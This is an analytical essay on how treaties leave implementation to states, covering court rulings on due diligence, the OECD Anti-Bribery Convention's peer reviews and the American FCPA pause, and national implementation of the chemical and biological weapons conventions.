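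The design failed inside the American system. The judgment was clear about the required result, and the United States accepted that it had to deliver it. The president wanted to comply but could not order the Texas courts to review the conviction. Those courts could have reviewed it, but no domestic law obliged them to. Congress could have passed a law requiring it but did not. The only outside enforcement was through the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The lack of a deadline in the 2004 judgment also made enforcement harder, since "a reasonable time" is hard to enforce against an execution date.

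The same judgment had more effect in Oklahoma. In May 2004, the state's highest criminal court stopped the execution of Osbaldo Torres, another of the prisoners, and ordered a hearing. The governor commuted his sentence to life imprisonment the same day. Leaving the means to the state did not by itself make the judgment ineffective, but the prisoners' rights depended on whether the officials with power over their cases chose to act.

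### What due diligence requires

A government usually cannot guarantee what companies will do, so treaties about private activities tend to oblige it to take proper care, a standard called due diligence. Two advisory opinions have given this standard a good deal of content, which helps it restrain a state that chooses its own institutions.

The earlier opinion concerns mining on the international seabed, where a company may operate only if a state sponsors it. Nauru had sponsored one such company and worried about how much it might have to pay if something went wrong. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) answered the question in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

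The law of the sea convention makes sponsoring states responsible for "ensuring" that their companies obey the rules. The Seabed Disputes Chamber read this as a duty to do the utmost, not to guarantee that every company complies. The state chooses its measures within its own legal system, but they must be "reasonably appropriate", which excludes anything arbitrary or in bad faith. It must also keep them under review, because measures that were once diligent enough may fall short as knowledge improves, and riskier activities demand more care.

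The Chamber did hold that a state cannot meet its duty simply by signing a contract with the company. This rule has a formal basis in the convention's text, which calls for laws, regulations and administrative measures, but the Chamber also gave functional reasons. The contract might not be public, so outsiders would struggle to verify that the state had done its duty, and only the company could hold the state to it. On this reasoning, an institution may be inadequate if other parties cannot check how it works, even if it controls the company well.

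Under the 2011 opinion, a sponsoring state is liable for damage only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused the damage. If a company pollutes the seabed despite its sponsor's diligence, the sponsor does not have to pay.

The International Court of Justice built on this work in its 2025 climate opinion. Quoting an earlier judgment, the Court said that due diligence means adopting suitable rules and also "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement". It called the standard stringent for climate change because the risk is serious and well established. It applied the standard even to the plans that each party to the 2015 Paris Agreement draws up for itself, rejecting some governments' argument that the content of these plans was up to them. Each plan must reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", and together the plans must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

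That last requirement is of limited help, because a shortfall in the total does not show whose plan is inadequate. The two opinions also differ in emphasis on poorer countries. The Chamber held that developing states generally owe the same duties as rich ones, partly to stop companies from seeking lenient sponsors. The climate judges let the standard vary with a country's capabilities and its past emissions. Such allowances seem tolerable for climate change, where damage accumulates from all countries' emissions and one country can partly compensate for another. They would be much more dangerous in a treaty against a single catastrophic event, which might begin in the country with the weakest controls.

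### When does a state breach a duty to prevent?

Catastrophes raise a harder problem about timing. Under Article 14(3) of the 2001 articles, a state that has a duty to prevent an event breaches that duty only when the event occurs, so even gross negligence beforehand is not yet a breach of it.

The International Court applied this rule in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). It held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing to restrain the Bosnian Serb forces, over whom it had influence, when they killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The duty was one of conduct, so Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbia could have stopped the massacre. It arose as soon as Serbia learned, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. But the Court added that Serbia would not have been responsible for its inaction if the genocide had not happened.

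Even after the genocide, the remedy was slight. The Court refused to award compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent it, because Bosnia had not shown that proper efforts by Serbia would have averted it. A state could thus neglect a danger for years and breach its duty only if genocide occurred, when it was too late to prevent it.

The timing also restricts what other states may do. In the 1970s Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube together. Hungary abandoned the work, and Czechoslovakia started to build an alternative that would divert most of the river on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary announced that it was terminating the treaty. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water that October, not while it was building, so Hungary's termination was premature.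 A government that responds to a rival's preparations for something far more dangerous could also be acting prematurely, unless the treaty prohibits the preparations themselves.

One way around the timing rule is for a court to order a state to act before anything has happened, which it can do because the duty to act begins when the risk arises. In January 2020, the International Court ordered Myanmar to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya, before it had decided whether there had been any. Such orders work only if the court has jurisdiction and the government obeys, and Medellín was executed despite one.

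The climate opinion may go further. Its judges said that a state under an obligation of conduct acts wrongfully if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, and that the duty to prevent environmental harm applies when there is only a risk of harm. Taken literally, this would make neglect a breach even if no harm followed. This reading is hard to reconcile with the 2007 judgment, and drafters would be unwise to rely on it.

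### Duties that fall due earlier

The obvious remedy is to add duties that a state can break before the catastrophe happens. There is good evidence that courts will enforce them. In 2015 the International Court of Justice dismissed Nicaragua's claim that a road Costa Rica was building beside a border river had caused significant harm, but it held that Costa Rica had broken international law by failing to assess the road's environmental impact before starting work. Costa Rica argued that an emergency decree exempted it from the assessment under its own law. The Court held that the decree did not affect its international duty.

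Preventive treaties need duties that fall due early and that somebody can check. Many such duties are obligations of result, so the common rule that preventive treaties need obligations of conduct is only half right. Under the Paris Agreement, a party that fails to submit its plan on time is in breach whatever happens to the climate. A treaty could likewise require each party to have an authority with the legal power to stop a dangerous project within a day, and a party could achieve that result through a court or a ministry.

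Early duties also have drawbacks. They can go out of date, particularly if they concern a fast-moving technology, and each step a treaty prescribes leaves states less choice of means. States may also treat the list of steps as their whole duty and claim, after a disaster, that they had done everything the treaty required. Dropping the general duty to prevent the event would therefore be a mistake, even though a breach of it comes too late to be useful on its own.

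Governments can also be wrong about their own institutions. When the US Senate considered the consular convention in 1969, the State Department assured it that no implementing legislation was necessary. If the convention had required each party, on joining, to declare in writing how it would put right a violation, the United States would probably have repeated that assurance. Only a trial run in a state court, with a real or invented prisoner, would have shown whether anyone could order the review, and it might have exposed the gap in American law decades before Medellín's execution.

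## How does the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention apply functional equivalence?

At least one treaty adopts functional equivalence by name. The *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997), usually called the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, requires each party to make it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win or keep business. Its parties are the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a few other states. The negotiators adopted official *Commentaries on the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997) alongside the text. Commentary 2 gives the aim as "a functional equivalence among the measures taken by the Parties", without requiring uniformity or changes in the "fundamental principles of a Party's legal system".

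### Why the negotiators chose equivalence

The United States made foreign bribery a crime in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977, after more than 400 American companies had admitted to paying substantial bribes. American businesses soon complained that their foreign rivals could still bribe freely. Most other OECD countries let companies deduct bribes from their taxable income. Talks at the United Nations collapsed in 1979. In 1988 Congress told the president to negotiate with the country's main competitors, and the next year the United States took the matter to the OECD.

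Mark Pieth, the Swiss lawyer who chaired the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, describes the treaty's origins in his introduction to Pieth, Low and Bonucci's *The OECD Convention on Bribery* (2014). For years the Group worked only on non-binding recommendations. In 1997, France and Germany pressed for a treaty, and the governments agreed to have one ready for signature by the end of the year. That left about six months, far too little time to unify laws that differed on matters as basic as whether a company can commit a crime. Pieth suggested borrowing functional equivalence from comparative law, so that the treaty could set goals and let each state choose how to meet them.

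The US Senate was another reason. A state joining a treaty can sometimes make a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes one of the terms for that state alone. The Senate was hostile to any treaty that barred reservations, according to Nicola Bonucci, a former legal director of the OECD, in Mignon Colombet and Bonucci's *Towards Plural Governance* (2021). The American negotiators feared that the Senate would reject the convention. But if the convention had openly allowed reservations, each government could have opted out of whatever it found inconvenient.

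The convention limits reservations indirectly. None of its articles mentions them, but its preamble calls equivalence "an essential object and purpose" and requires ratification "without derogations affecting this equivalence". When a treaty does not mention reservations, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows them unless they are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. States could keep their own legal systems, but a reservation that weakened equivalence would therefore be invalid.

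### What a prosecutor has to prove

The Working Group expected states to criminalise foreign bribery in one of four ways. They could pass a special statute, rely on a general bribery law, extend their law on bribing domestic officials, or put the offence in a law on unfair competition. Japan chose the last option. Pieth says the Group was willing to accept this, provided that ordinary prosecutors and judges handled the cases, not competition authorities. The Group presumably set this condition because a competition authority might treat bribery as a commercial matter.

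Commentary 3 gives a fairly precise test for whether a differently worded offence is equivalent. A state may define bribery however it likes, as long as a prosecutor doesn't have to prove anything more than the convention's own definition requires. Suppose a country's law punishes payments that induce an official to breach his duty. The convention's definition does not mention a breach of duty, but the law still passes if every official is taken to have a duty to act impartially. It would not pass if the prosecutor first had to prove what duties the official had under his own country's law, which might be difficult if that country's government is uncooperative.

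The test also applies to countries that copied the convention word for word. The Group examined their statutes as thoroughly as those of other countries, because courts in different countries can interpret the same words differently.

The convention defines penalties by their function too. Prison terms must be long enough to allow extradition and legal assistance between countries, since many states cooperate only on sufficiently serious offences. Each party must also be able to confiscate the proceeds of bribery or impose "monetary sanctions of comparable effect". The United States and Korea chose fines, and the Group did not object. Lawyers normally distinguish the two, because a fine depends on guilt and confiscation depends on where the money came from.

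### Germany's fines for companies

The hardest differences to accommodate concerned companies. Article 2 obliges every party to make companies liable for foreign bribery "in accordance with its legal principles". Under Article 3(2), a state whose law does not apply criminal responsibility to companies can use non-criminal sanctions, including financial ones, if these are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The commentaries also list sanctions other than fines, such as excluding a company from public contracts, placing it under court supervision or winding it up.

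Germany relied on this option. Its criminal law punishes personal guilt, which German lawyers traditionally thought a company could not have. Instead, the authorities can impose an administrative fine on a company if one of its managers commits an offence or fails to supervise the staff properly. The Working Group accepted this liability and then examined how large the fines were and how often the authorities imposed them.

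German law originally capped the punitive part of a company's fine at 1 million euros, which is trivial for a multinational, though the authorities could add whatever the company had gained from the offence. When Munich prosecutors fined the engineering company Siemens 395 million euros in December 2008, only 250,000 euros of that was punitive. The Group pressed for higher fines, and in 2013 Germany raised the cap to 10 million euros.

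Germany was weaker at imposing the fines. According to Pieth, it convicted 69 individuals but only six companies of foreign bribery between 2005 and 2010. German prosecutors generally have to pursue an individual if they have enough evidence, but they can choose whether to seek a fine against the company. In its 2018 review, the Group praised Germany's record against individuals and wanted more cases against companies. An administrative fine can thus satisfy the treaty in principle even if officials use it too rarely to deter bribery.

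Bonucci points out that countries can also have the same institution on paper and get very different results. He imagines two countries that both hold companies criminally liable for bribery. In one, a company is guilty only if its governing body approved the bribe. In the other, the law presumes that the company is at fault whenever an employee pays a bribe. A manager in the first country can protect the company by not telling the governing body about the bribe.

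In 2009 the OECD responded with guidance on the minimum standard for company liability. According to Pieth, a state that does not want strict liability can punish companies for failing to supervise their staff or run an adequate compliance programme. Under the guidance, companies also cannot escape liability by bribing through subsidiaries or agents. The guidance is an annex to a non-binding recommendation, but Bonucci regards it as an agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, which lets reviewers measure national laws against it.

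This made the standard easier to check and left states less freedom. Bonucci describes the result as de facto harmonisation on several topics. As evidence, he cites Germany's 2021 plan to introduce corporate criminal liability, which the convention did not require. But the German parliament never passed the bill, so a state can still resist harmonisation if it thinks its own institution is good enough.

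### Prosecutors and peer reviewers

Article 5 leaves investigations and prosecutions to each party's own rules but does not allow them to be influenced by national economic interest, the effect on relations with another state, or the identity of the suspect. The commentaries say that prosecutors should use their discretion "on the basis of professional motives". A party may have elected prosecutors, career civil servants or investigating judges, provided none of them drops a case to protect an important exporter. Compliance is difficult to check because officials rarely write down such a reason.

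The Working Group, which consists of the parties' own representatives, is responsible for checking. Its reviews have developed in phases:

- Phase 1 examines the text of a country's laws. About a third of the countries had major defects that they needed to fix immediately, according to Pieth, and the Group then reviewed the amended laws again.
- Phase 2 examines how the country applies its laws. The examiners visit it and may interview up to 100 people, including officials and businesspeople.
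- Phase 3, which the Group designed in 2009, is a shorter review that concentrates on enforcement and on problems left over from earlier rounds.
- Phase 4 began in 2016 and adapts the review to each country's circumstances.

Phase 1 tests technical compliance, and the later phases increasingly test effectiveness. In each phase, the country under review answers a questionnaire, and examiners from other member countries prepare a report with the OECD's staff. The whole Group then debates it. The country can add a dissenting opinion but can't block the report, a rule known as "consensus minus one". The OECD publishes every report.

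After a Phase 2 or 3 review, the country reports back orally after one year and in writing after two. If the country does too little, the Group can write to its ministers, send a delegation, repeat the review or criticise it publicly. The Group can also warn investors to take extra care with the country's companies, as OECD slides explain.

Ukraine has not yet gone through these reviews. Infokava's *Ukraine joins the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2026) reports that it completed its accession in December 2026, a month after its parliament passed a law clarifying corporate liability. Russia's participation in the Group has been suspended since April 2022 because of its invasion of Ukraine. China has attended as an observer but is not a party. Most of the states that have submitted to this unusually intrusive review were already on reasonably good terms, so their acceptance of it is weak evidence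 that rivals would accept anything similar.

### Britain and the BAE investigation

The United Kingdom ratified the convention in December 1998 and at first relied on its old general bribery laws. It did not clearly extend them to foreign officials until February 2002.

In the following years, the Serious Fraud Office investigated BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms manufacturer, over sales to Saudi Arabia. It stopped the investigation in December 2006, after Prime Minister Tony Blair urged the Attorney General to consider the consequences of continuing. The government said that Saudi Arabia might otherwise stop cooperating against terrorism. But Pieth says that public statements by Blair and the Attorney General indicated that wider economic and political considerations had influenced the decision.

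Campaigners challenged the end of the investigation in court, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 2008 that it was lawful. The Working Group considered a different question, because Article 5 could forbid a decision that domestic law allowed. It demanded a further review of Britain and published the results in October 2008. The Group implicitly accepted that an extreme threat might force a state to suspend a case, but said Britain should reconsider once the threat was no longer imminent.

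The Group was at least as worried about British law, even though Britain had corporate criminal liability and Germany did not. A reviewer who checked only for such liability would have passed Britain and failed Germany. But British prosecutors usually had to prove that someone at the top of the company was personally involved, and ten years after ratification Britain had not convicted any company of foreign bribery. Germany had imposed administrative fines on several companies by 2010, despite the faults in its system of fines.

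The Group demanded completely new legislation and told Britain to report on its progress twice a year. It also sent a delegation to help with the drafting. Pieth says it threatened to consider trade sanctions. In the published wording, the Group warned more mildly that business partners and development banks might need to be more careful with British companies.

Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. Under section 7, prosecutors no longer need to find a guilty director. A company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

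This is the best evidence that the Group's pressure works, though the change came more than eleven years after ratification. The pressure helped change the statute, but the Serious Fraud Office never reopened the Saudi investigation, and dropping that investigation was what had caused the crisis. In 2010 BAE agreed to pay $400 million in the United States, so American prosecutors did part of the work that British prosecutors had abandoned.

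### Equal laws, unequal enforcement

By the end of 2024, the parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, and had imposed 201 administrative and civil sanctions. But 16 of the 46 parties had reported no sanctions of any kind, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). The number of individuals criminally sanctioned each year fell from about 30 between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 between 2022 and 2024.

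Earlier figures for the two countries with the best-known records show how much results can differ even between active enforcers. The American figures come from the OECD (2010).

| Country | Period | Individuals | Companies | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2002–2010 | 71 | 88 | Criminal and civil cases |
| Germany | 2005–2010 | 69 | 6 | Convictions, with administrative liability for companies |

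The American figures cover a longer period and include civil cases, so the comparison is rough. But the two countries penalised similar numbers of individuals, while the United States penalised nearly fifteen times as many companies. That difference is too large to ignore when deciding whether Germany's fines were equivalent to American corporate liability.

A low number of cases does not prove that a country's institutions are inadequate. A small country with few exporters may have few bribes to prosecute, and a law that deters bribery well will produce few cases. Many bribery cases also involve several countries, and one of them may leave the prosecution to another. Knowing how each country handled credible allegations against its companies would be more informative. A country that investigated ten allegations and dropped them for lack of evidence has a much stronger claim to adequate institutions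 than one that never investigated any.

Still, it would be surprising if none of the 16 countries' companies had paid a bribe in 25 years. The convention was also supposed to remove the advantage companies gain from bribing, which it can do only if all the major exporting countries enforce it. If one country's companies can bribe safely, their competitors lose contracts and ask their own governments for leniency. A claim of equivalence based only on the parties' laws therefore leaves out enforcement, the part of the bargain that matters most to them.

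### Would uniform laws help?

In *The "Fight Song" of International Anti-Bribery Norms and Enforcement*, Kuehl (2019) argues that the remedy is more uniformity. She sorts major economies by enforcement, with Germany, Italy, South Korea and the United States at the top. Australia, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom come next, followed by Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Russia and Turkey. She wants the parties to adopt clear statutes modelled on the FCPA, longer and more uniform time limits for prosecution, protection for whistleblowers, and heavier penalties.

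Some of this would probably help, because a short time limit can end a complicated international case before anyone has gathered the evidence, however willing the prosecutor is. But Denler (2022), in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention's Necessary Dual Commitments*, finds that the convention has already been remarkably successful at harmonising the laws. Every party has passed legislation, yet a handful of countries do most of the enforcing. If that is right, the other countries would still need prosecutors with the money, training and political support to use an American statute if they adopted one.

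Pieth thinks the critics underestimate the convention's effects, because prosecutors need time to learn how to run international cases and outsiders can't see many of the investigations. He also argues that companies fear consequences other than convictions. When the press reported that the Norwegian oil company Statoil had signed a $15.2 million contract with a small consultancy for help in Iran, the suspicion of bribery cut Statoil's market value by over $1 billion in little more than a week. Three of its leaders, including the chairman and the chief executive, stepped down before an inquiry could begin.

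The Statoil case shows that bribery can have serious consequences before anyone goes to trial. But Statoil was listed in New York and came from a country that enforces the convention, so we can infer little from it about companies from the 16 countries without a sanction. Pieth also chaired the Group for most of the period he was assessing. His argument for flexible laws, which Denler's criticism does not really contradict, is stronger than his argument that enforcement was catching up.

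### The American pause

American enforcement had partly made up for inactivity elsewhere, but other governments did not always welcome it. The Gauvain report, which the French government commissioned in 2019, accused the United States of using the FCPA for economic warfare, mainly against European companies. President Donald Trump made nearly the opposite complaint in February 2025, as Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues (2026) note in *FCPA Enforcement*.

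Trump ordered a 180-day pause in most FCPA enforcement. He also told the Attorney General to write new guidelines prioritising American interests and "American economic competitiveness with respect to other nations", according to Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). The order's title, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *President Trump Presses Pause on FCPA Enforcement* (2025), names "American Economic and National Security" as its purpose. Lawyers have disagreed since the BAE case about whether the convention has a national security exception. The economic purpose is harder to defend, because Article 5 expressly forbids considering national economic interest.

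The Justice Department effectively ended the pause on 9 June 2025 by issuing the guidelines. A senior official must now approve each new investigation. Mondaq's *A Guide For Foreign Companies After FCPA Pause* lists the factors that prosecutors should weigh, which include:

- links to drug cartels and other international criminal organisations
- harm to specific, identifiable American companies
- threats to national security, for example through bribery over ports or critical minerals
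- large bribes, elaborate concealment or obstruction of justice
- whether foreign authorities are willing and able to prosecute the same conduct

Some of these are ordinary professional criteria. Every prosecutor has to choose between cases, and the convention itself asks parties to consult about who should prosecute when several could. But favouring cases in which American companies lost business seems to conflict with Article 5. If two companies paid identical bribes, the one whose defeated rival was American would be more likely to be prosecuted. Justice Department officials answer that they will pursue corruption that harms American interests whatever the culprit's nationality, but the test is still harm to American interests, so the conflict remains.

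The number of corporate cases has fallen sharply. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which handles civil cases, concluded 17 in 2023 and 15 in 2024, with penalties of over $1.7 billion in 2024, according to *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments 2024 FCPA Year in Review* (2025). In the second half of 2025, two companies reached agreements with the department and prosecutors indicted a third. The Commission brought no new FCPA cases in 2025.

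McBride (2026) reports in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* that the Justice Department's list for 2026 contained one corporate enforcement action, against Scoular, when the department last updated the page in July. Scoular agreed to pay over $10 million because its customs brokers had bribed Mexican officials. Some of the money had reached people associated with cartels, although Scoular's staff did not know this. The department also declined to prosecute Balt, a French medical device company that had reported its own misconduct and reached a parallel settlement in France.

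Prosecutions of individuals have continued. In October 2026, two former executives pleaded guilty to FCPA conspiracies, and a judge upheld the conviction of a former banker over bribes in Ghana, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). But the Justice Department has tried to drop some prominent older prosecutions. In *A Year Later*, Nephew (2026) concludes that the pause and staff cuts have weakened American enforcement and leadership against corruption.

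The OECD's January 2026 summary of the Working Group's data refers in general terms to "political pressures on the rule of law" but does not mention the pause, and its figures end before Trump took office. The Group had praised American enforcement for years. In October 2022, it found that the United States had fully implemented five of the Group's nine latest recommendations (OECD, 2022).

Those recommendations did not anticipate this kind of change. The FCPA's prohibition on bribery has not changed since before February 2025, so the United States would still pass a review of its statute. A uniform law on the American model, as Kuehl proposed, would not have prevented the change either. In 2008 the Group could tell Britain exactly which law to replace, but in the American case it would have to persuade a government to change its instructions to prosecutors, which a later government could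 reverse without Congress's approval.

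## What do the chemical and biological weapons treaties leave to each state?

The two main treaties against chemical and biological weapons let each party choose its own institutions. They do so even though a country may discover a weakness in its law on nerve gas only when somebody uses the gas, whereas bribery does its damage slowly enough to give a country time to improve a weak law. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties and an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Biological Weapons Convention has almost as many parties but no inspectorate, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what inspection adds.

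### What the chemical treaty fixes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, sets common rules for what the parties need to ban or know about collectively. No party may develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Each must declare any weapons it has, the factories that made them, and the civilian plants that handle certain dangerous chemicals, which the treaty sorts into three schedules, or lists. OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared sites. A party that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if a three-quarters majority votes to do so within 12 hours.

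Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to ban its people and companies from doing anything the treaty forbids to states, back the ban with criminal law, and extend that law to its nationals abroad. Each party must also designate a National Authority to deal with the OPCW and the other parties. It does this "in accordance with its constitutional processes", so it decides how long the prison terms are, who grants licences and which ministry houses the National Authority. Article VI also requires each party to ensure that toxic chemicals are used only for permitted purposes, which means regulating and overseeing the industry, as VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide for governments, explains.

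Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of some inks, but it can also be used to make mustard gas. In Britain, a company that makes several tonnes of it a year reports to the energy department, which houses the National Authority. In the United States, the company would report to the Commerce Department, while the Secretary of State directs the National Authority. Both governments must then send the OPCW the same kind of declaration by the same date. Forecasts for such chemicals are due at least 60 days before the year begins, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

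Since 2013 the OPCW has used a checklist of seven "initial measures" that every party needs, even one with no chemical industry to declare: definitions, controls on dangerous chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, jurisdiction over nationals abroad, a legal basis for further regulations, and a National Authority. Its staff apply the list with some flexibility. For example, a country that puts its prohibitions in a general penal code may be unable to include the treaty's definitions there. The staff then take into account any domestic law that gives treaty definitions legal effect, and if there is none, they ask the government how its courts would treat those definitions.

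### How many parties have the laws?

As of 31 July 2025, two thirds of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention said that they had everything on the checklist, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), which also compares the figures with earlier years.

| Implementing legislation | 2013 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all initial measures | 107 | 128 | 130 |
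| Covers some of them | 35 | 36 | 36 |
| None adopted or none reported | 47 | 29 | 27 |

At the average pace since 2013, about two countries a year, the remaining 63 would take more than thirty years to adopt a full set of laws. Yet all 193 parties except Somalia have designated a National Authority, so many states have set up the office without giving it all the laws it needs to apply. Setting up an office is easier than passing a law. Of the 27 countries in the last row, 25 have a draft law, but some of these drafts have been stalled for years.

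The OPCW relies on what governments tell it about their laws. In 2025, 136 parties answered its request for an update, but only 9 of the 27 without reported legislation did. For parties that didn't answer, it generally carried over the previous year's assessment. Some governments reported less complete laws than in earlier years, partly because they keep poor records of their own legislation, and some National Authorities don't hear about new laws from other ministries. Even an accurate count would measure only technical compliance, such as whether a country has a penalty for making nerve agents, and not whether its police could recognise a nerve agent laboratory.

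A recent change to the treaty's lists shows that a country's choice of legal form can matter. In November 2019, after the attempted murder of a former Russian spy in England with a Novichok nerve agent, the parties agreed to add agents of this type to Schedule 1, the most restricted list. The change bound every party from 7 June 2020. Some national laws refer directly to the treaty's lists, so they can update automatically. Others copy the lists into a statute, a regulation or an export-control list, which the state must then amend. Five years later, 82 parties had given effect to the change, with or without an amendment, and 12 were working on it. The other 99 had not acted or had not told the OPCW.

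The treaty already banned using Novichoks as weapons, because it covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. But where a country's list is out of date, the licensing and reporting rules that should reveal production early may not apply. A treaty on a faster-moving technology would have this problem more often, but could reduce it by requiring national laws to refer to the treaty's current list.

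### How an American law narrowed the treaty

The United States first proposed challenge inspections with no right of refusal in 1984, then became one of the first parties to restrict them. Amy Smithson, an American arms control analyst, describes how in *Still Rudderless* (1999), her review of the Chemical Weapons Convention's first two years. Congress passed the implementing act in October 1998, eighteen months after the convention entered into force.

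Much of the act merely fits the treaty to American institutions. The US constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, so if the owner of a site refuses to admit a challenge inspection, officials must obtain a criminal search warrant from a judge. The act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, requires probable cause for the warrant and requires that the judge see the accusing state's evidence. The convention lets a state take account of its constitutional limits on searches if it makes every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in some other way.

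Three other provisions change what the treaty does:

- The president may refuse any inspection that he determines "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States".
- No sample that inspectors collect in the country may go to a laboratory outside it, under another section of the U.S. Code. The convention lets inspectors send samples to laboratories that the OPCW has approved.
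- Companies do not have to declare mixtures containing certain commercial chemicals unless the concentration is high. American officials had informally agreed with other governments on a threshold of 30 per cent, but the act raised it to 80 per cent.

A president who refused an inspection on these grounds would still put the United States in breach of the treaty, but the breach would not give the inspectors access to the site.

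Officials in the Clinton administration defended the presidential power as standard wording that nobody would use. They also suggested that an American mobile laboratory could analyse the samples in the United States. Smithson replied that other governments would doubt an American analysis of an American sample, just as Washington would doubt a suspected cheater's analysis of its own. An American laboratory could do the same chemistry as a foreign one, but the two would not be equivalent under the treaty, because part of a laboratory's job is to produce results that rival states believe.

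Two countries told the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani, that they would copy the American ban on exporting samples. Other governments followed the example of American officials, who had resisted attempts to tag, sample and weigh chemical munitions during inspections. Russia and South Korea repeated the Americans' reasons almost word for word, and India objected to weighing equipment. Because the United States was also late in declaring its industrial sites, countries including Italy, China, France and Germany threatened to stop inspections of their own sites.

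Most of this evidence comes from confidential interviews, and some of these governments would probably have resisted inspectors even without an American example. Still, the copying is plausible, because an exemption that one major power claims is hard to deny to the others. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so no president had to use the refusal power.

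### A poisoned doorknob in Pennsylvania

The American constitution also affected who may punish a crime under the treaty. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread toxic chemicals on a doorknob and other property of her husband's mistress. The mistress got a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act, and she pleaded guilty to two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon, according to the American Society of International Law.

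All nine Supreme Court justices voted in June 2014 to reverse the judgment against Bond. The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) reasoned that the Constitution leaves local crime mainly to the states, and that federal law should not intrude unless Congress clearly says it should. It found no such statement in the act, although the act's definition of a chemical weapon is broad enough to cover what she used.

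The ruling in *Bond v. United States* did little harm to the treaty. Every American state punishes assault, and Article VII does not specify whether national or local prosecutors should bring a case. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Court, treated Pennsylvania's law as sufficient, though the state's prosecutors had chosen not to charge Bond with assault. The ruling mostly moved a minor case from one implementing institution to another. It also left some doubt about how serious a poisoning must be before the federal act applies.

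Three justices would have gone further and held that the treaty power did not let the federal government punish Bond at all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014). The *Medellín* ruling had left Congress able to make an international promise binding on the states. If Congress could not do so for matters the constitution normally leaves to the states, the United States might be unable to perform some treaties without the cooperation of all fifty.

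### Sarin and the missing Japanese law

A country with no law against these weapons runs a much greater risk than one that assigns prosecution to the wrong body. In the early 1990s, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo took advantage of the fact that no Japanese law specifically prohibited making the nerve agent sarin. The cult had its own chemists, made sarin, and built a plant near Mount Fuji intended to produce it by the tonne.

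| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January 1993 | Japan signs the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| November 1993 | The cult makes its first sarin |
| 27 June 1994 | Members release sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people |
| 20 March 1995 | Members release it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands |
| 5 April 1995 | Japan promulgates its law implementing the convention |
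| 21 April 1995 | Japan promulgates a separate law on sarin and similar substances |
| 15 September 1995 | Japan ratifies the convention |

The treaty had not yet entered into force, so Japan was not breaking it. Its drafters had put at least two years between signature and entry into force, partly to give governments time to pass such laws, as the US Senate Intelligence Committee noted. Japan still had no implementing law when the cult attacked Tokyo, more than two years after signature. It then promulgated one within 16 days, so its constitution can hardly have caused the delay.

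An earlier law against making sarin might have prevented the Tokyo attack. In late 1994 police identified sarin residues in soil near the cult's compound, which would have been strong grounds for a search if making sarin had been a crime. But the police already had other reasons to investigate the cult, including suspicions of kidnapping and murder, and still moved slowly. They were wary of its legal status as a religious organisation, and the evidence was split among several prefectures' forces. When they raided the compound, two days after the subway attack, they were investigating a kidnapping.

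Groups like Aum can also choose which country to work in. Aum owned a remote sheep station in Western Australia, where it apparently tested sarin on sheep in 1993. The OPCW (2026) still bases its counter-terrorism work on a 2001 decision, which states that full implementation "is in itself a contribution to global anti-terrorist efforts". If so, the 27 countries without reported legislation put other countries at risk as well as themselves.

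### The biological treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, leaves far more to each party's discretion. Article IV requires each party, again "in accordance with its constitutional processes", to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development and possession of biological weapons. It does not mention criminal penalties, a national authority or a report on the measures taken. CBW Events, which covers the convention's meetings, calls a treaty without effective implementation "essentially just a declaration of intent".

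The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention later agreed to exchange information every year about their laboratories, vaccine plants and legislation. Many do not, and nobody has the authority to check what the rest submit. A party that suspects a violation can consult the accused state or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

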